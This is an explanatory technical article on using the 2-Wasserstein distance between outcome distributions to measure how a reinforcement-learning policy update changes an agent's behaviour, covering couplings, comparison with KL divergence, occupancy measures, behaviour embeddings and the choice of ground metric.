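# Measuring how a policy change shifts an agent's outcomes with the 2-Wasserstein distance

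## Policies, outcomes and the distance between two distributions

The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, it can measure how much a trained agent's results change when someone changes the agent's parameters. Suppose engineers retrain a walking robot and want to know whether it still behaves as it did. Comparing average scores can miss a change, because two versions of the robot can have the same average even if one falls over much more often. The distance between their full score distributions is above zero in such a case.

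### How a policy produces a distribution of outcomes

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one. If the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process. Often the agent has no direct access to the state and works from an observation of it, such as a camera image.

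An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many authors discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives after k steps by γ^k, for some γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. It is usually probabilistic, so in state s the policy assigns probability π_θ(a | s) to each action a. Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected return.

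Two runs of the same policy usually produce different returns. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the sources of this randomness. The environment draws a starting state, and the policy draws an action. The environment then draws the next state given the current state and action. The last two draws repeat until the episode ends. This procedure defines a probability distribution over trajectories, which are whole sequences of states, actions and rewards.

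An outcome is whatever an observer records from a trajectory. For now it is the return, though it could also be a cost or a count of accidents. Applying the recording rule to every possible trajectory and keeping the probabilities gives a distribution over outcomes, called a pushforward, which we write as P_θ. The parameters influence P_θ only through the agent's actions, and the environment determines what follows from those actions.

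If training changes θ to θ′, the outcome shift is W2(P_θ, P_θ′), the 2-Wasserstein distance between the outcome distributions before and after.

The spread inside P_θ comes from running one fixed policy many times. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, distinguish it from the spread across possible updates. They start from one θ, update it separately with many random batches of training data, and run each resulting policy to get its return. These returns vary with the batch as well as with any randomness in the environment. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, the standard deviation of the returns was about 799 for policies trained with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and about 196 for a variant that penalised heavy tails in the predicted returns. The outcome shift after any one update therefore depends partly on chance, because the same update rule with another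 batch would have produced a different θ′.

### Couplings, W1 and W2

People usually picture a Wasserstein distance as the effort needed to reshape one pile of sand into another. That effort depends on how much sand moves and how far it travels.

A ground metric d(x, y) measures the distance between two individual outcomes. For returns, the natural choice is the absolute difference |x − y|. For more complex outcomes, the choice requires care because it can change the measured shift.

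A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution over pairs (X, Y) in which X follows P and Y follows Q. It describes a way to move probability from P to Q by giving the amount that goes from each x to each y. Probability at a single point can be split among several destinations. For example, if P puts all its probability on one point and Q puts half on each of two others, the coupling sends half to each.

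Many couplings usually exist, and the Wasserstein distances take the cheapest:

W1(P, Q) = the minimum over couplings of the average of d(X, Y)

W2(P, Q) = the square root of the minimum over couplings of the average of d(X, Y)²

For example, one policy might have four equally likely returns of 2, 10, 10 and 10, and another might have 6, 6, 6 and 14. One coupling pairs the 2 with the 14 and each 10 with a 6, so the average squared difference is (144 + 16 + 16 + 16)/4 = 48. Another pairs the 2 with a 6, two of the 10s with the other 6s, and the last 10 with the 14, which reduces the average to (16 + 16 + 16 + 16)/4 = 16. No coupling gives a smaller average, so W2 is its square root, 4. The pairing is used to calculate the distance and doesn't imply that a particular episode under one policy corresponds to a particular episode under the other.

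W2 is a metric on distributions whose average squared distance from some reference point is finite. Bounded returns always meet this condition. W2 is zero only if the two distributions are identical, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from P to R is never more than the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. When W2 compares returns, it has the same units as the returns. It has no sign, so a policy that gets much better and one that gets much worse can have the same outcome shift.

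### The one-dimensional case and its three parts

When the outcome is a single number, nobody has to search over couplings. The quantile function F⁻¹(u) of a distribution gives the value below which a fraction u of the outcomes fall, so F⁻¹(0.5) is the median. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard result that the cheapest coupling matches equal quantiles, the worst with the worst and the median with the median. With F⁻¹ and G⁻¹ as the two quantile functions,

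W2² = ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))² du

and W1 is the integral of |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| over the same range. For two equally long lists of equally likely returns this means: sort both lists, subtract entry by entry, and average the squares or the absolute values.

Now suppose an update changes the walking robot's four equally likely returns from 10, 10, 10 and 10 to 10, 10, 10 and 2. Three of the four matched pairs are equal and the fourth differs by 8, so W1 is 8/4 = 2. The average squared difference is 64/4 = 16, so W2 is 4.

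The number 4 alone does not describe the change. *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables*, a 2011 paper on data whose entries are themselves distributions, sets out an exact split of squared W2. Let μ and μ′ be the two means, σ and σ′ the two standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between the two quantile functions. Then

W2² = (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)² + 2σσ′(1 − ρ)

To derive the formula, we expand the square inside the integral and average each term. When u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, F⁻¹(u) has distribution F, so the average of F⁻¹(u)² is μ² + σ². Likewise, the average of G⁻¹(u)² is μ′² + σ′². By the definition of correlation, the average of the product F⁻¹(u)G⁻¹(u) is μμ′ + ρσσ′. Adding the first two averages, subtracting twice the third, and collecting terms gives the formula.

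In the split, (μ − μ′)² is the location term, (σ − σ′)² is the size term and 2σσ′(1 − ρ) is the shape term. In the robot's case, the mean falls from 10 to 8, so location contributes 4. The standard deviation rises from 0 to √12, so size contributes 12. Shape contributes nothing because one standard deviation is zero. (The correlation has no natural value when one distribution has no spread. *Basic statistics for distributional symbolic variables* sets it to 0, but the shape term is zero whatever the correlation.) The total is 16, as before, and three quarters of it comes from the new spread in outcomes.

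The earlier pair, 2, 10, 10, 10 and 6, 6, 6, 14, differs only in shape. Both lists have mean 8 and variance 12, so the location and size terms are zero, and comparing only means and standard deviations would show no change. Here ρ is 1/3, which makes the shape term 2 × 12 × 2/3 = 16. The policy has gone from usually doing well and sometimes failing to being usually mediocre and sometimes excellent.

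*Fast identification of differential distributions in single-cell RNA-sequencing data with waddR* (Schefzik, Flesch and Goncalves, 2021) uses the same split to compare gene activity between groups of cells. In some of their simulations, one distribution had a single peak and the other had two, yet the shape term was negligible because the difference in standard deviations was so large that it dominated the other terms. Only the correlation ρ indicated a difference in shape, so it is useful to report ρ alongside the three terms. Schefzik and colleagues call the squared quantity "the 2-Wasserstein distance" for convenience, and a reader who mixes the conventions will confuse a distance of 4 with its square, 16. They also note that no similar split is readily available for W1.

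A small distance limits how much some summaries of the returns can change. From the split, neither the mean nor the standard deviation can change by more than W2. For the bad tail, *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. If W1 is at most ε, the expected returns differ by at most ε and the CVaRs by at most ε/α. In the robot's case, the average over the worst quarter of episodes falls by 8, from 10 to 2, which is exactly the limit ε/α = 2/(1/4). The quantile formula and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give a corresponding limit of W2/√α, which is also 8 here.

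### The contrast with KL divergence

Machine learning more often compares distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions over separate values it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The formula uses the probabilities of the outcomes but not their sizes, so a return of 2 and a return of minus a million are only labels in the sum.

The KL divergence is infinite if P gives some probability to an outcome that is impossible under Q, because the ratio of the two probabilities is then infinite. Zhu and colleagues give the simplest example, two distributions that each put all their probability on a single point. If the points differ, KL is infinite however close they are, while W1 is the distance between them. If an agent always earned 10 and now always earns 9.99, the KL divergence between its old and new outcome distributions is infinite, but W2 is 0.01.

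The problem remains even when the two distributions overlap. In the table, the old returns are always 10, 10, 10, 10, and the return from the one bad episode after the update varies.

| New returns | W1 | W2 | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 9 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 10, 10, 10, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 10, 10, 10, −1000 | 252.5 | 505 | 0.29 |

KL in the other direction, new against old, is infinite in every row because the old policy never produced the fourth return. Neither direction distinguishes a small drop in return from a catastrophic one. Bellemare and colleagues partly blame this insensitivity to the values of outcomes for the poor results of their early experiments with KL between continuous densities. Grouping returns into bins or smoothing the distributions can keep KL finite, but the result then depends on the bin width or the amount of smoothing.

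KL is still useful when outcomes are categories with no meaningful distance between them, and it is easy to minimise by gradient descent. But for returns, costs and damage, it ignores how far apart the outcomes are, which is what an engineer most wants to know.

### Did the policy change, or the world?

The outcome distribution P(θ, E) depends on the environment E as well as the policy parameters θ, so returns can shift even when θ stays the same. Changing the parameters to θ′ in the same environment shifts the outcomes by W2(P(θ, E), P(θ′, E)), while changing the environment to E′ under the same policy shifts them by W2(P(θ, E), P(θ, E′)).

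Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line with some care. They factor a single step of interaction into five components:

- the distribution of starting states
- the mechanism that turns a state into an observation
- the implementation of the policy
- the dynamics that produce the next state
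- the mechanism that produces the reward

They call a change a "distributional shift" only when at least one of the functions behind these components changes. Ordinary updates to θ do not count, however much they alter the data, so an update can produce a large outcome shift without a distributional shift. They class changes in return distributions as observed effects, separate from the sources.

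Movement in the environment does not by itself create a distributional shift. If obstacles advance one cell per step under a fixed rule, every step looks different, but nothing has shifted. Replacing that rule with random moves would change the dynamics.

The policy's implementation is part of neither the environment nor θ, but it can also affect outcomes. A company may store a trained network's weights at lower numerical precision so that the network runs on cheaper hardware. The policy's actions may then differ, even though there has been no further training. Wibowo and colleagues count this as a component shift. Measuring the effect of an update to θ therefore requires running the old and new policies on the same hardware at the same precision.

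Outcomes can change greatly even when the policy's parameters θ stay fixed. Wibowo and colleagues cite results from the Robust Gymnasium benchmark in which a PPO policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had an average return of 5751 in its training conditions but 901 when random noise with standard deviation 0.10 was added to its observations. W2 between the two return distributions is at least the difference in their means, about 4850.

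If the policy and the environment both change between two measurements, the distance reflects both changes. By the triangle inequality, it is at most the policy's shift in the old environment plus the environment's shift under the new policy. The two shifts can't be recovered from the total, and they can even cancel. For example, if an update lowers the return by three points in every episode and a change in the environment raises it by three, the distance is zero. Wibowo and colleagues describe a related case with observations. An agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. The camera shows "left" with probability 0.7 both times, although both the starting probabilities and the camera have changed. They treat finding an unknown source of change from its observed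 effects as an open problem. The dependable way to isolate the policy's effect is to run the old and new policies in the same environment.

### Where the approach comes from

One of the two lines of work behind the measure is distributional reinforcement learning, which studies the whole distribution of the return rather than only its mean. The idea goes back to the 1970s, but Bellemare and colleagues argued in 2017 that it deserved a central place. Their theory uses Wasserstein distances. For a fixed policy, an agent can improve its estimate of the return distribution by repeatedly combining the immediate reward with an estimate of what follows, discounted by γ. Each step multiplies the largest Wasserstein distance between any two estimates by at most γ, so repeated steps converge to the true distribution. The same guarantee fails for KL and for total variation, another measure based on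 overlap.

Their algorithm still trained with KL, over a fixed grid of 51 possible returns, because they could not minimise a Wasserstein loss from sampled transitions. It set a new state of the art on a number of Atari games. In Space Invaders, the learned distributions kept the return from losing separate from the returns from surviving, whereas a mean would have blended them into a value the agent would never get. But the contraction result compares estimates for one policy, so it does not bound the distance between the outcomes of two policies.

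The other line of work uses optimal transport, the mathematics of couplings and their costs, to compare policies. Zhu and colleagues survey its uses. Imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, often compares occupancy measures, the discounted distributions of the states and actions that each policy visits. Other methods limit how much a policy can change in one update. For example, *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) penalises the squared W2 distance between the action distributions of successive policies. *Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a policy as a map from states to a space of action distributions, with W2 as the distance.

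Lazzati and Metelli's work is the closest to the outcome shift. They compare two policies by the W1 distance between their return distributions, so that an imitator reproduces an expert's attitude to risk as well as the expert's average return. They train the imitator to make this distance small, whereas the outcome shift is measured after the policy changes, but the two quantities are nearly the same.

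The distance between two policies' action distributions may not reflect how much their returns differ. Two policies can press different buttons that do the same thing, so their actions are far apart but their returns agree. At the edge of a cliff, a difference of a few degrees in steering can lead to very different returns even though the actions are close.

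## Choosing which outcomes to compare

The outcome shift can reveal a policy change only if the change alters what the observer records, which so far has been the return. An observer could instead record the reward at each step, a list with the return and several safety costs, the share of time the agent spends in each state, or a custom summary of the whole trajectory. Every choice leaves something out, and an update that changes only what is left out gives a distance of zero, however harmful it is.

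### Step rewards and returns

Step rewards are easy to collect because every episode provides many of them. The observer pools the rewards from all episodes and compares the old policy's pool with the new policy's. Pooling discards information about which rewards came from the same episode.

Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps and each step pays 0 or 1. Policy A earns 50 ones and 50 zeros in every episode. Policy B earns 100 ones in half of its episodes and 100 zeros in the other half. Half of each policy's rewards are ones overall, so the distance between the step-reward distributions is zero. But A's return is always 50 and B's is either 0 or 100, so every coupling pairs returns that differ by 50, and the W2 distance between the return distributions is 50. If an episode is a day and a reward of 1 means a town's water pump is working, A supplies water for half of every day, while B supplies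 none on half of all days.

Comparing returns can also miss changes. A policy C that earns 0.5 at every step has a return of 50 in every episode, just like A, so the distance between their returns is zero even though the distance between their step rewards is 0.5. Adding up the rewards discards how they were spread over the episode, so neither record can replace the other. The full sequence of 100 rewards keeps both kinds of information, but comparing distributions in 100 dimensions takes far more episodes.

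The observer also has to decide whether to discount rewards. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in training, a penalty of 100 at step 500 lowers the return by about 0.66. An undiscounted return counts late accidents in full, so it is usually the better record when episodes have a limited length.

### Recording costs next to the return

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two equally long corridors, and its reward depends only on how quickly it delivers the parcel. Its return is 60 either way, but in one corridor it knocks over three plant pots on every trip. If an update moves all its trips into that corridor, the W2 distance between the returns before and after the update is zero.

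Now let the outcome be a pair, the return and the number of broken pots. The update moves every episode from (60, 0) to (60, 3), so W2 is 3, using straight-line distance between pairs. If the update moves only a fifth of the episodes, W2 is √(0.2 × 9), or about 1.3. This distance gives one broken pot the same weight as one point of return, and a different weighting would change W2.

Each trip's return and number of broken pots should stay paired, because comparing them separately can miss a change in how they are related. Suppose half the trips return 60 and half return 100, and the robot used to break three pots on each trip that returned 60 and none on the others. After an update, it breaks three pots on each trip that returns 100 and none on the others. An engineer would want to know about this change, but the separate distributions of returns and broken pots are the same as before, so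 comparing each one gives a distance of zero. The optimal coupling of the pairs matches (60, 3) with (60, 0) and (100, 0) with (100, 3), which gives a W2 of 3.

### What a summary can lose, and what it can stretch

The return and the pair are both functions of the trajectory. Such a function can give different trajectories the same value, which hides the differences between them. But if two policies produce the same distribution of trajectories, they also produce the same distribution of any function of the trajectory.

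A summary function f can increase the W2 distance between two distributions, but its Lipschitz constant limits the increase. The function has Lipschitz constant L if the distance between f(x) and f(y) is never more than L times the distance between x and y. Applying f to both distributions multiplies W2 by at most L. To see why, take the optimal coupling of the original distributions and apply f to both members of every pair. This gives a coupling of the summaries in which no pair is more than L times as far apart as before. The optimal coupling of the summaries has a root-mean-square distance no larger than that of this coupling, so the bound holds.

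Policies A and B are an example of this stretching. Any reward sequence from A differs in 50 places from a sequence of all ones or all zeros, so the Euclidean distance between them is √50, and W2 between the distributions of sequences is about 7.1. Summing 100 rewards has a Lipschitz constant of √100 = 10, so W2 between the distributions of returns can be at most about 71. It is actually 50, which is larger than 7.1 even though the return keeps less information than the sequence, so distances computed from different records can't be ranked against each other.

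Some useful records have no finite Lipschitz constant L. For example, a yes-or-no record of whether a robot arm touches a person can jump from 0 to 1 when the arm's position changes only slightly. Recording the smallest gap between the arm and the person avoids this jump and also shows near misses.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time and what it does there. For a state s and an action a it is

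ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the total equal to 1. As Zhu and colleagues set out, the expected discounted return is the average reward under ρ divided by 1 − γ. For episodes of a fixed length, a plain average over the steps can replace the discounted one.

Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, use the W1 distance between occupancy measures as the size of a policy update. They add up these distances over a training run and divide by the direct distance from the first policy to the last, so a ratio near 1 means that training took an almost straight path. They also use a bound that goes back to Pirotta and colleagues (2015). If the expected reward changes by at most L_R per unit of distance between state-action pairs, then

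|J − J′| ≤ L_R W1(ρ, ρ′)/(1 − γ)

where J and J′ are the two expected returns. With γ = 0.99, L_R = 1 and a W1 of 0.02, the expected return can change by at most 2. The bound covers only the expected return, and the rest of the return distribution can move further.

Occupancy measures do show the robot's change of corridor, since the robot visits different places, but they would show a harmless detour just as clearly. Their main weakness is that, like the pool of step rewards, they average over episodes. For example, an agent might pull one of two levers at each of 100 steps, where one lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. One policy tosses a coin before every pull to choose the lever, while another tosses a coin once at the start of the episode and uses the same lever throughout. Under both policies, the agent is equally likely to pull either lever at every step, so the occupancy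 measures are identical. But the first policy's returns mostly fall between 40 and 60, while the second's are either 0 or 100, and W2 between the two return distributions is about 46.

The policy that tosses once has to remember the result. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states that for any policy in a discounted problem, some randomised policy that looks only at the current state has the same occupancy measure. You therefore can't tell from an occupancy measure whether an agent uses memory. The equivalence can fail when there is no discounting and visits add up to infinity. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives the example of a policy that picks between two actions at random on the first step and always takes the first of the two after that. No memoryless policy can match its occupancy measure. Nkhumise and colleagues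 note that each policy with no memory and a fixed rule has its own occupancy measure, and their method depends on this.

One remedy is to keep a separate occupancy measure for each episode. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The agent walks to the fork, then goes back with probability 1/6, right with probability 1/2 or left with probability 1/3. The ordinary occupancy measure blends these three journeys into a single measure. The paper's method instead gives a distribution over three occupancy measures, one for each journey, with those probabilities.

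A record of each episode's occupancy measure gives the whole return distribution for any reward that is a fixed function of the state. For each episode, the observer averages the reward under the occupancy measure and divides by 1 − γ to get the return. An engineer can therefore define a new reward after the episodes have run and compute its return distribution without running the policy again. Wiltzer and colleagues point out that this method fails if the reward is random, because the random part can depend on the path the agent took.

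Two policies can be compared by their distributions of per-episode occupancy measures, using two nested Wasserstein distances. The inner distance compares the occupancy measures of two episodes, and the outer distance uses it as the ground metric to compare the policies. Suppose the states are "paid" and "not paid", at distance 1, and all steps are weighted equally. Every episode of policy A spends half its time in each state. Every episode of policy B stays in one state throughout, and half of B's episodes are in each state. The inner W2 between any episode of A and any episode of B is √0.5, so the outer W2 is also √0.5, or about 0.71. Pooling each policy's episodes before comparing them gives a distance of zero, because both policies spend half their total time in each state.

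### Behaviour embeddings

A behaviour embedding is any function that maps a whole trajectory to a point in a space with a distance. Simple examples are the return and the episode's own occupancy measure. The observer applies the embedding to every episode and compares the two resulting distributions, one for each policy.

Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning*, proposed using the Wasserstein distance to compare policies by their trajectories, partly because KL divergence ignores how far apart two trajectories are, just as it does with returns. They also considered a telecommunications network in which two control policies perform equally well but rely on different links. An operator would like to have both in case some links fail, but comparing returns wouldn't distinguish them.

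In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a 7 × 10 grid of hilly terrain from corner to corner. The embedding was the number of visits to each cell divided by the length of the trajectory. A term in the training objective pulled the agent's distribution of visits towards that of the best route. Over 12,000 episodes, agents trained with this term often found a nearly optimal route, while agents trained without it often did not. In a second experiment, with two goals on a plane, the embedding was only the agent's horizontal position. A term with the opposite sign drove two policies apart until each went to a different goal.

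These embeddings discard a lot of information. Dividing by trajectory length maps an agent that spends two steps in every cell to the same point as one that spends one step in each, although the first takes twice as long. Horizontal position was enough to separate the two goals, but it would not show whether an agent took a dangerous path further up or down.

Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint whose published version followed in 2020, widened the choice:

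| Embedding | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Where the episode ended | How the agent got there |
| Visits to one chosen state | Time spent in that state | Everything else |
| Visits to every state | Time spent in each state | The order of visits |
| All actions in sequence | What the agent did at each step | What happened as a result |
| Total reward | The return | How the agent earned it |
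| Reward still to come at each step | The full reward sequence, by subtraction | Anything the reward ignores |

With total reward as the embedding, the distance compares return distributions. The last embedding separates policies A, B and C from one another, because subtracting neighbouring entries recovers each step's reward, but it still would not show the broken plant pots.

Pacchiano and colleagues also relate visit counts to average visits. If the distance between two lists of counts is the sum of the absolute differences, then W1 between the two policies' counts is at least the total difference in their average visits. W1 can be much larger than this difference, as in the A and B example, where the average visits are equal but W1 is 100 because A's counts are always (50, 50) and B's are (100, 0) or (0, 100). For problems with finitely many states and actions, Pacchiano and colleagues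 prove that two policies are equal if the distance between their counts of state-action pairs is zero. This can only apply to states that the policies reach, since choices in other states never affect the counts.

Another option is to compare actions without running any episodes. The observer draws states from a chosen distribution and records the policy's action in each. This can reveal a changed response to an emergency that almost never occurs in ordinary episodes, but it doesn't show what that response would lead to.

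Pacchiano and colleagues do not claim that any embedding is best, and they used different ones in their experiments. For a simulated four-legged robot that had to get around a barrier, they used the reward still to come, and for a moving point with a similar barrier, they used the final state. They and Abdullah and colleagues both used the distances to steer training, in a smoothed form that takes less computation than an exact Wasserstein distance. Pacchiano and colleagues suggest detecting anomalies in agents as a future use, but they did not test it. Their results support the idea that embeddings carry usable information about behaviour, but do not show how well W2 on those embeddings would detect a harmful update.

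### The order of events

Visit counts and occupancy measures largely treat an episode as what Zhu and colleagues call a "bag of states", an unordered collection. (Discounting preserves a little information about timing, because earlier visits weigh more.) Suppose a robot clears a jammed machine by approaching it, switching off the power, reaching in and leaving. After an update, it reaches in before switching off the power. Each of the four states still occurs once, so the distance between the two bags is zero.

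This problem occurs in imitation learning, where several methods treat a video of the agent and a video of an expert as unordered collections of frames and reward the agent for a low transport cost between them. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) gives an example where an agent that reaches all the subgoals in reverse order gets the same reward as one that reaches them in the correct order.

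Time windows restore some of the information about the order of states. Chang and colleagues (2024), whose method Zhu and colleagues describe, compare pairs of consecutive states instead of single states. The robot's safe sequence contains the pair "switch off, reach in", while the dangerous one contains "reach in, switch off", and the two sequences have no pair in common.

Comparing pairs of consecutive places can miss a change in the order of events. Suppose a hospital robot starts at its dock, visits an infectious ward, returns to the dock, visits a sterile laboratory and returns again. If it swaps the two visits, the pairs stay the same, because each trip starts and ends at the dock. Windows of three places reveal the swap, because "ward, dock, laboratory" occurs only in the first version. A window must be long enough to include both visits, so if the robot waits at the dock for ten steps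 between trips, the window has to cover twelve steps.

Another approach restricts the coupling. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) uses a mask to control which steps of one trajectory may match which steps of the other. In the version that Zhu and colleagues describe, step i may match step j only if |i − j| is at most k, and the cost of a match is an average over a short window of frames. They report that moderate values of k and of the window length reduce false matches while still allowing modest differences in speed.

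A smaller k detects more changes in order but tolerates less delay. In the machine example, the two events swap neighbouring positions, so k = 1 still allows the old matches and the distance stays at zero. Setting k = 0 detects the swap, but it also penalizes the robot for doing everything correctly one step late. The mask can also break the triangle inequality. For example, three trajectories might differ only in whether a single event happens at step 1, 2 or 3. With k = 1, the distance is zero between the first and second and between the second and third, but nonzero between the first and third. An outer W2 distance built on this comparison is therefore not guaranteed to be a metric.

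It is often simpler to include the relevant history in the state. If the state records whether the power is on, then reaching in with the power on and reaching in with it off are different states, so the change appears even in an unordered collection of states.

### A procedure for choosing the record

The choice can start from the harms that the engineers want to catch:

1. List the harms as events that could happen in an episode. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague to check, while "the robot reaches into a machine that is switched on" is not.
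2. For each harm, write down two episodes, one with the harm and one without, and make their records as similar as possible. Assume that the agent can make up a penalty elsewhere. If three broken pots cost 15 points and a faster corridor saves 15 points, the return is unchanged even though the reward penalises breakage.
3. If the two records are the same, add a channel that separates them, such as a count of broken pots, the smallest gap to a person or a flag for a forbidden order of events. The channel needs a sensor or log that actually captures the event.
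4. Compute the record for each episode before comparing policies, and run the check again with half the episodes containing all of the harm and the other half none, since pooling could hide that pattern.

The list will miss harms that nobody thought of, so engineers can keep a broad embedding, such as visits to every state, alongside the specific channels. The broad embedding would have shown the robot's move to the other corridor even if nobody had thought about plant pots. It also responds to harmless changes, so someone has to look at the episodes to find out what the robot is doing in that corridor.

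## Choosing the ground metric and the order of the distance

The ground metric defines the distance between two episodes' records, and therefore determines which changes count as large. The absolute difference is a suitable default for returns, but categories, pairs and whole trajectories have no default metric.

### Three outcomes under two metrics

Suppose a delivery robot's episodes end in "delivered", "late" or "collision". Under the old policy, the robot delivers on time in 90% of episodes and is late in 10%. Engineers are considering two updates, both of which lower on-time deliveries to 80%. Under the slower policy, the robot is late in the other 20% of episodes. Under the colliding policy, it is late in 10% and collides in 10%.

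An equal-distance metric puts any two different outcomes at distance 1. A severity metric keeps "delivered" and "late" at distance 1 but puts "collision" at distance 10 from both. Under either metric, the optimal coupling leaves 90% of the probability where it is and moves the other 10% out of "delivered". If that 10% moves to "collision", the average squared distance under the severity metric is 0.1 × 10² = 10, so W2 is √10.

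| Change from the old policy | W2, equal-distance metric | W2, severity metric |
|---|---|---|
| To the slower policy | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| To the colliding policy | 0.32 | 3.16 |

The probabilities are the same in both columns. The two updates are equally large under the equal-distance metric, but the change to the colliding policy is ten times larger under the severity metric.

The metric can also change the coupling, as Zhu and colleagues stress when they call the ground cost a modelling choice. Suppose the engineers place the outcomes on a line, with "delivered" at 0, "late" at 1 and "collision" at 10. Moving 10% of the probability straight from "delivered" to "collision" still has a transport cost of 10. The optimal coupling now moves 10% from "late" to "collision" and replaces it with 10% from "delivered", which lowers the transport cost to 0.1 × 81 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. W2 falls to 2.86, although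 the robot collides just as often.

The distances must also obey the triangle inequality. If "late" is at distance 1 from both other outcomes, "delivered" and "collision" can't be more than 2 apart. An engineer who enters 10 anyway can still use the result, but it is no longer a distance between policies.

Severity metrics have a precedent in computer vision. In *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene. The usual training loss depends only on the probability given to the correct label, so it penalizes mistaking a car for road as much as mistaking it for a bus. They replaced this loss with a Wasserstein loss whose ground costs reflect how dangerous each mistake is. These ground costs are asymmetric, since labelling a person as road is worse than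 labelling road as a person. Asymmetry suits a classifier, where one of the two labels is the truth. For two policies, it would make the distance depend on the direction of comparison. Engineers can instead measure a symmetric distance and then separate harm from improvement.

### Total variation as a special case

The equal-distance metric leads back to an older measure. The total variation between P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

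TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

If every distinct pair of outcomes is at distance D, then

W_p(P, Q) = D × TV(P, Q)^(1/p)

To see why, take any coupling (X, Y) of P and Q. The distance between X and Y is D if they differ and 0 if they are equal, so the average of its p-th power is D^p times the probability that they differ. This average is smallest when X and Y are equal as often as possible. The probability that both equal x is at most the smaller of P(x) and Q(x), and these limits add up to 1 − TV. A coupling can reach all of these limits at once, because the remaining probability in P and in Q has the same total and can be paired in any way. The smallest average is therefore D^p × TV, and its p-th root is the formula.

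Both updates to the delivery robot have a TV of 0.1, so W2 is √0.1, or about 0.32, for each, as in the table. Liu and colleagues note that W1 likewise reduces to TV, and that this makes it quick to compute but means it doesn't distinguish between wrong categories.

The equal-distance metric works even worse for returns, because it ignores how far apart they are. If an agent's constant return falls from 10 to 9.99, the total variation distance (TV) is 1 and W_p is D, the distance the metric assigns to any two different outcomes. Both values would be the same if the return fell to −1,000,000.

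### Units and weights

When the outcome combines several quantities, the ground metric depends on their units. Suppose each outcome consists of a robot's return in points and the smallest gap between the robot and a person. An update lowers every return by 2 points and every gap by half a metre. With the gap in metres, W2 is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.1. With the gap in centimetres, it is √(2² + 50²), or about 50, and the change in return hardly affects it.

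Zhu and colleagues recommend normalising quantities with different units, such as joint angles and positions, before combining them. A common method is to divide each quantity by its standard deviation under the reference policy. This makes their spreads comparable, but not necessarily their importance. If the reference policy collides once in 10,000 episodes, the standard deviation of the collision count is about 0.01, so one collision counts as 100 standard deviations. If it never collides, the method fails because the standard deviation is zero. The scale should also stay fixed after the first measurement, because recomputing it after an update that doubles the spread would halve the measured distances.

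The alternative is an explicit exchange rate. For return r and number of collisions c,

d² = (r − r′)² + w²(c − c′)²

where w is the number of points that one collision is worth. Let w be 50, and suppose an update adds one collision to 1% of episodes and leaves the returns alone. Then W2 is 50 × √0.01 = 5, the same as if every episode had lost 5 points. Engineers who find that equivalence absurd should change w. It is easier to argue about such a comparison than about the number 50.

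The weighted distance also has a useful lower limit. Every coupling of the pairs also couples the returns with each other and the collisions with each other, so

W2²(pairs) ≥ W2²(returns) + w² W2²(collisions)

If the left side is larger than the right, the difference comes from a change in which returns occur together with which collisions. In the earlier example, where the robot began to break pots on its high-return trips, both terms on the right were zero, so the whole distance came from the change in pairing.

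### Scaling and shaping the reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every return, and every difference between returns, by c. W1 and W2 are therefore both multiplied by c. Rescaling does not change which policies are optimal, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, so engineers often rescale rewards to make training easier. An alarm threshold of 5 points then has to be multiplied by c too. If the training software adjusts the scale during training, the old and new policies' returns have to be recomputed on a single scale.

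The effect of adding a constant to every step's reward depends on episode length. If all episodes have the same length, every return shifts by the same amount and the distance stays the same. If lengths vary, the returns of longer episodes shift more, so the distance can change. For example, if two episodes of 10 and 20 steps have equal returns, adding 1 to the reward at each step makes their returns differ by 10.

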